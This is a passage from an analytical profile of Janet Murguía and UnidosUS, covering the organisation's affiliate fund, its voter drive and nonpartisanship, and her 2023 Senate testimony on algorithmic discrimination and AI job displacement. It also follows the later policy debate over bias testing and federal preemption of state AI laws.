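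### Money for affiliates and a drive for voters

At the July 2026 conference in Austin, Texas, Murguía's organisation announced a $50 million Affiliate Legacy Fund. It had already paid out $5 million, which it said had reached more than 120 communities as emergency aid, legal help for immigrants and support to keep local groups running.

The fund is an endowment, so UnidosUS will invest the money and spend mainly the returns. At a typical rate of 4 or 5 per cent, $50 million would provide $2 million to $2.5 million a year, little more than a tenth of what UnidosUS gave in grants in 2025. Affiliates would benefit mainly from the flexibility. Donors often tie grants to a particular project, but a local group could use this money for rent or an unexpected surge in legal cases. When it announced the fund, UnidosUS did not say how much of the $50 million was cash and how much was pledges.

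The other announcement was a voter coalition with three Latino civic groups: the LULAC Institute, Mi Familia en Acción and the Latino Victory Foundation. They promised to contact more than five million Latino voters and register 250,000 new ones. Hernández (2026), in *Organizaciones anuncian alianza para movilizar a más de 5 millones de votantes*, adds that they planned 3.5 million home visits and personal conversations and aimed to raise Latino turnout by at least 5 per cent over two years. They would work in more than 40 states until 2028, giving priority to nine, including Texas, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

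The registration target was ambitious but not implausible. According to InfluenceWatch, UnidosUS claims to have registered more than 800,000 voters in the 2010s, or about 80,000 a year, and four organisations would share the work of meeting the new target. The contact target is a weaker measure of success, because many of those five million people would vote anyway. Turnout is closer to what the coalition wants to change, although candidates, competitive races and other campaigns also affect it. A fair test would compare turnout among voters whom canvassers reached with turnout among similar voters they did not reach.

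### Is UnidosUS nonpartisan?

US law bars charities like UnidosUS from supporting or opposing candidates but allows some lobbying. In its 2024 filing, UnidosUS reported lobbying but no campaign activity. The separate UnidosUS Action Fund, which works under looser rules, spent $552,098 that year, according to ProPublica's *Unidosus Action Fund Inc*. This was less than 1 per cent of what UnidosUS spent.

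A charity's leader may legally take political sides in a personal capacity, and Murguía has done so. She had worked for a Democratic congressman, president and presidential candidate before she joined NCLR, and she endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, calls her a "strident critic of the Republican Party", citing her 2015 remark that the party was being "Trumpified".

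Critics can find more evidence of partisanship in her guest lists. The members of Congress, governors and state legislators whom UnidosUS named as speakers in Austin were all Democrats, and so were the members of Congress it quoted from the 2025 conference. Republicans may have declined invitations, as George W. Bush did in his first term. In 2014, however, NCLR's honourees included four Republican senators.

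Murguía's speech against Obama is the best evidence of her nonpartisanship, because she attacked a Democratic president in an election year at some risk to her access to the White House. But she attacked him for enforcing immigration law too harshly, so the speech shows independence from Democratic leaders more than sympathy with Republican policy. UnidosUS meets the legal test of nonpartisanship, but its goals and allies put it much closer to the Democrats.

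Latino voters are politically divided. In 2022 Murguía co-wrote an article acknowledging polls in which Latinos preferred Republican policies on the economy and inflation, but she saw no danger of a majority voting Republican. Her prediction held narrowly in 2024, when Trump won nearly half of Latino voters. Many of the people she seeks to represent voted for the president whose deportations she now opposes.

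## How artificial intelligence entered her agenda

Murguía's earliest known statement on artificial intelligence (AI) dates from 13 September 2023, when she took part in the first AI Insight Forum. She was then in her nineteenth year in charge of UnidosUS. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, had convened the forums, a series of closed meetings, to prepare for a law on AI. He led the first one with Mike Rounds, a Republican senator.

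The 22 panellists included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer had also invited civil rights groups and labour leaders, and that each guest had three minutes to speak. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Murguía came to talk about loans, jobs and home internet. Civil rights groups had an interest in AI because lenders, landlords and employers were already using software to sort applicants, and civil rights law covers those decisions whether a person or a program makes them.

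Confino (2023) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to holding the meeting behind closed doors. More than 60 senators attended. According to The Hill, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI. The guests did not agree on how to regulate it or which agency should do it.

### Her argument to the Senate

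Murguía could give little detail in three minutes, but *Written Statement of Janet Murguía* (2023) set out her full argument. It starts with algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats a group unfairly. Developers train such systems on records of past decisions. If lenders used to turn down Latino applicants unfairly, a model trained on their files will tend to do the same, and its refusals will be added to the records used to train later models. Murguía saw this risk in credit, jobs and housing, and complained that applicants often did not know that an AI system had screened them out.

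She also argued that developers should have to make their systems fairer than the people they replace, because merely matching present practice would lock in existing discrimination. She thought this was achievable because a developer can adjust a model. But she did not define a fair result. A lender could aim for equal approval rates or equal error rates, and it usually can't achieve both where groups differ in income or credit history.

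Murguía next argued that people who are offline leave less data for developers to collect, so a system may work badly for them. This is more convincing for chatbots, which learn largely from text on the internet, than for credit models, which learn from financial records. Her own examples also complicate the argument, because a family missing from one set of data can be exposed by another. She said immigrants faced enforcement sweeps "because they need water in their homes", apparently meaning that agents had traced them through utility records.

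Murguía wrote that Latinos would account for 78 per cent of new workers between 2020 and 2030, but that many lacked digital skills and were therefore "particularly vulnerable" to losing their jobs to technology. Without action, AI could widen the income gap.

She concluded that Congress should require developers to involve the people most affected, from the first design to the measurement of results, and that those people should have a say in how, "or even whether", a tool is built. Federal guidelines already called for consultation, but she said it was not happening.

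This was her boldest demand and the least developed. Her word "whether" implies that communities could stop a product, but she did not explain who would speak for them or what would happen if they disagreed. Murguía wanted community organisations to have "a powerful seat at the table", which would give UnidosUS and its affiliates a larger role. That is no reason to dismiss the idea, but a law would need rules for choosing the representatives.

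### Checking her figures

Murguía wrote that 57 per cent of Latinos aged 16 to 64 had low or no digital skills. *On the Frontlines* (Galdámez, Zong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, traces this figure to the National Skills Coalition, a group that campaigns for job training. The figure covers only Latinos in work, not all those of working age. The national average was 31 per cent, which Murguía left out although it would have helped her case.

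She gave no source for her statement that "as many as" 35 per cent of Latino households lacked consistent internet access at home, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. A month later she said "some 35%", turning an upper limit into an estimate. The UCLA researchers, using census surveys from 2018 to 2022, reported that 18 per cent of employed Latinos in California had no high-speed internet at home. That figure is lower but not directly comparable, because it covers a single state and leaves out people without jobs, who are probably less likely to have a connection.

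The 78 per cent figure makes sense only as a share of the workforce's net growth, after subtracting the people who retire or otherwise leave. Latinos make up nearly a fifth of the workforce, so they can't be almost four-fifths of everyone who starts a job.

Her claim about displacement is harder to check, but the UCLA study is a useful test. Galdámez and colleagues rated each occupation's risk of automation from 0 to 0.99, using scores that Frey and Osborne published in 2017. They then examined the 20 largest occupations in California with scores of 0.70 or more. Of the 4.5 million workers in those occupations, 2.3 million, or 52 per cent, were Latino, compared with 38 per cent of all the state's workers. No other racial or ethnic group was overrepresented.

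This supports Murguía to the extent that Latinos in California hold more than their share of jobs that experts considered easy to automate, but it does not show that AI is taking those jobs. The scores are older than today's chatbots and rate whole occupations, whereas newer studies look at separate tasks and tend to find that people will work alongside the technology. The scores also measure what machines could do rather than what employers will pay for, and low wages can make a machine a poor investment. Landscaping and construction labouring are both on the list, and Latinos do more than three-quarters of that work in California, but software that writes text poses little direct threat to either.

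The study gives little support for the link she drew between digital skills and displacement. Many of the jobs that chatbots can most easily affect are office jobs, which people with few digital skills rarely hold. Poor digital skills probably matter more later, when a worker needs to retrain or a job changes. The researchers give the example of a worker who can send a text message but can't use an employer's app to confirm arrival at a customer's house. Nearly a third of employed Latinos have limited English, which keeps many of them from taking online courses.

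### Benefits, and Biden's order

In *Equitable Approaches to AI Are Sorely Needed*, an article published the next month, Murguía also saw "breathtaking promise" in AI for communication between people who speak different languages, for health research and for lessons adapted to each pupil. She wrote that well-designed chatbots could help new employees learn faster and stay longer. She wanted public money for community organisations to train Latinos for digital jobs, and she wanted employers to hire for skills. Latinos were 17 per cent of workers but 8 per cent of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

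She also said Congress should concentrate on "solutions in the near term" while building safeguards for emerging uses that "pose a future risk", though she did not name those uses.

At the end of that October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies to promote the responsible development of AI. Murguía welcomed it for recognising both the potential of AI and "the real danger it poses". In the same release, UnidosUS asked for much more than the order contained. It wanted bans on AI for mass surveillance, predictive profiling and autonomous weapons, and on facial recognition without a court order. It also wanted independent audits, a consumer rating system and two new public bodies, one to study the ethics of AI and one to fund training in the communities affected.

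President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The kind of law Murguía had asked Congress to pass would have been harder to undo.

### The staff take over

After 2023 the work on AI passed largely to UnidosUS's policy staff, led by Laura MacCleery, its senior policy director. In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies what safeguards to apply when they used AI. In UnidosUS's *OMB Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence Takes Two Steps Forward*, MacCleery welcomed these minimum standards but pointed out that officials could exempt a system if they thought the safeguards would impede their work. Officials could also avoid the safeguards where AI informed a decision without being its "principal basis". An immigration officer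 who followed a program's advice could presumably claim in almost any case that the advice was not the principal basis for the decision.

That June a House committee removed the civil rights provisions from a bipartisan privacy bill. The provisions would have barred companies from using sensitive personal data to discriminate and required them to test their algorithms before use. Claudia Ruiz, a policy analyst at UnidosUS, asked the committee to postpone its session in *Congress Should Delay Privacy Rights Bill Until Civil Rights Protections Are Restored*. Senator Ted Cruz had called the earlier version "woke", and MacCleery (2024) replied in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* that the tests would protect everyone, citing a Bloomberg investigation in which a hiring system based on ChatGPT marked down white men for some jobs. The bill never became law.

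MacCleery also gave the programme a slogan, "Values, Voice, and Investment", in remarks to a federal advisory committee (UnidosUS, 2024). Most of the remarks expanded on what Murguía had told the Senate. The main addition was a proposal for public dashboards showing how large models perform in use, so that regulators would not have to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

### The coalition letter of July 2026

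UnidosUS took its latest major position on AI in a joint letter on 16 July 2026. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 groups, wrote it to the Democrats who chair a House commission on AI, and UnidosUS was one of the 30 organisations that signed it. Murguía's name is on the letterhead because she is one of the Leadership Conference's directors, but she did not sign personally.

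In explaining how AI discriminates, Murguía had concentrated on biased and missing data. The signatories added that a system can treat people unfairly even when its data are sound, for example by giving too much weight to a quality that an employer prefers but does not require. A system's results can also distort its later decisions. A program that sends police to a district may count the extra police activity there as extra crime, and then send more officers.

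They had four main demands:

- mandatory bias testing, including audits by independent outsiders, in areas such as housing, employment, credit and health care
- disparate impact liability for the companies that build AI systems and those that use them
- no preemption, meaning no federal override of state AI laws
- money for retraining and for routes into the jobs that AI creates

The signatories also wanted limits on the collection of personal data, and a right for individuals to sue.

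Under the disparate impact rule, a practice can be unlawful because it affects a protected group unequally, even without proof of intent. For example, a lender might use a model that lowers scores for short credit histories, and so approve 70 per cent of white applicants but 50 per cent of Latino ones. In the usual legal test, the rejected applicants must first show that gap. The lender can answer that credit history helps predict who will repay. The applicants can still win if they show that another model would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap. Murguía had told the Senate that the law requires lenders to look for these "less discriminatory alternatives" but that they often don't. She simplified somewhat, since in court the people suing generally have to produce the alternative.

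The rule matters more for AI than for human decisions, because an AI system can produce a result that nobody at the lender intended or even knew about. The Trump administration is trying to eliminate the rule. The signatories' best argument in the letter was that without it, victims would have to prove intent, which is nearly impossible, and companies would have a reason not to examine their own systems.

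Their evidence on jobs is weaker. They cited a report that AI is now the reason companies most often give for cutting jobs, but companies may prefer to blame new technology rather than poor sales.

### One national standard or many state laws

Trump made the opposing case in an executive order of 11 December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that differing state laws make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some of these laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders.

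One serious argument for having Washington set the rules on AI is that a small company selling hiring software nationwide might otherwise have to meet dozens of different state requirements on notices, testing and records, while a large competitor can afford the lawyers. Some Latino organisations agree that Washington should set the rules. The LIBRE Initiative, a conservative group, published a letter in February 2026 urging Congress to override certain state laws on AI.

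Trump's complaint about bias was aimed at Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. He argued that the law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. These goals do conflict when an accurate prediction produces unequal outcomes. But the usual disparate impact test allows unequal outcomes if a company can justify the practice that causes them and no fairer one works as well. The objection is stronger against Murguía's 2023 statement, in which she wanted systems to do better than present reality but did not say how much accuracy a company should give up.

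Trump could not cancel state laws by order, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Latham & Watkins' *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the threat applies to money for planning, outreach and similar work, not for laying cable. A state could therefore lose money for getting people online because it had tried to protect them from biased software. Murguía had raised both causes in the same statement. The firm doubted that the order offered an easy way to win in court, and advised companies to keep obeying state law for now.

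Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, replied the same day in *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws*. She recalled that the Senate had rejected an earlier block on state laws by 99 votes to 1, and said her coalition could not support a ban on local protections while there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". A strong federal law would remove that objection, so her position leaves room for a compromise. The letter of July 2026 leaves less room, because the signatories asked Congress to exclude "any preemption language".

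A House bill may test how firmly the coalition holds to its demand. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, so they could probably require a bank to test its lending model for bias but not require the model's developer to hire an auditor. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would meet most of the coalition's concerns, though not its literal demand.

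Congress had passed no such law by the end of November 2026. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law in May with a weaker one, based mainly on notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. Opponents of state regulation got much of what they wanted there without a federal statute. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so the commission that received the coalition's letter will belong to the majority party.

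### How much room AI has now

AI takes up little of UnidosUS's published agenda. In August 2026, a month after signing a letter that warned of possible mass job losses, the organisation released *Breaking Barriers, Building Prosperity*, its plan for Latino workers. The plan covers training, protection at work, and wages and benefits, and does not mention AI. Some of its proposals, such as apprenticeships, skills-based hiring and councils that give employees a say in decisions, would help workers whose jobs AI changes. But UnidosUS presented them as answers to the low pay and insecure work that Latino workers already faced.

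AI is also missing from the organisation's summary of its 2026 conference. The most closely related item is an award to Building Skills Partnership, a California affiliate that teaches digital literacy to cleaners and other property workers. Its staff advised the UCLA researchers on automation.

The omission is understandable. UnidosUS notes in the workforce plan that Latino voters consistently put jobs, wages and the cost of living first, and deportations have taken up much of Murguía's attention since 2025. Rivera Cotto (2026), in *Votantes latinos respaldan mayor supervisión de la IA*, reported that almost eight in ten Latino registered voters considered stronger oversight of AI urgent, but people can call an issue urgent when a pollster asks about it and still care more about the cost of living. Even so, a plan for the next decade of Latino employment should have included something about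 AI, since Murguía had strongly linked the two in 2023.

Her known statements on AI under her own name all date from that year, and none of them discusses catastrophic risk.
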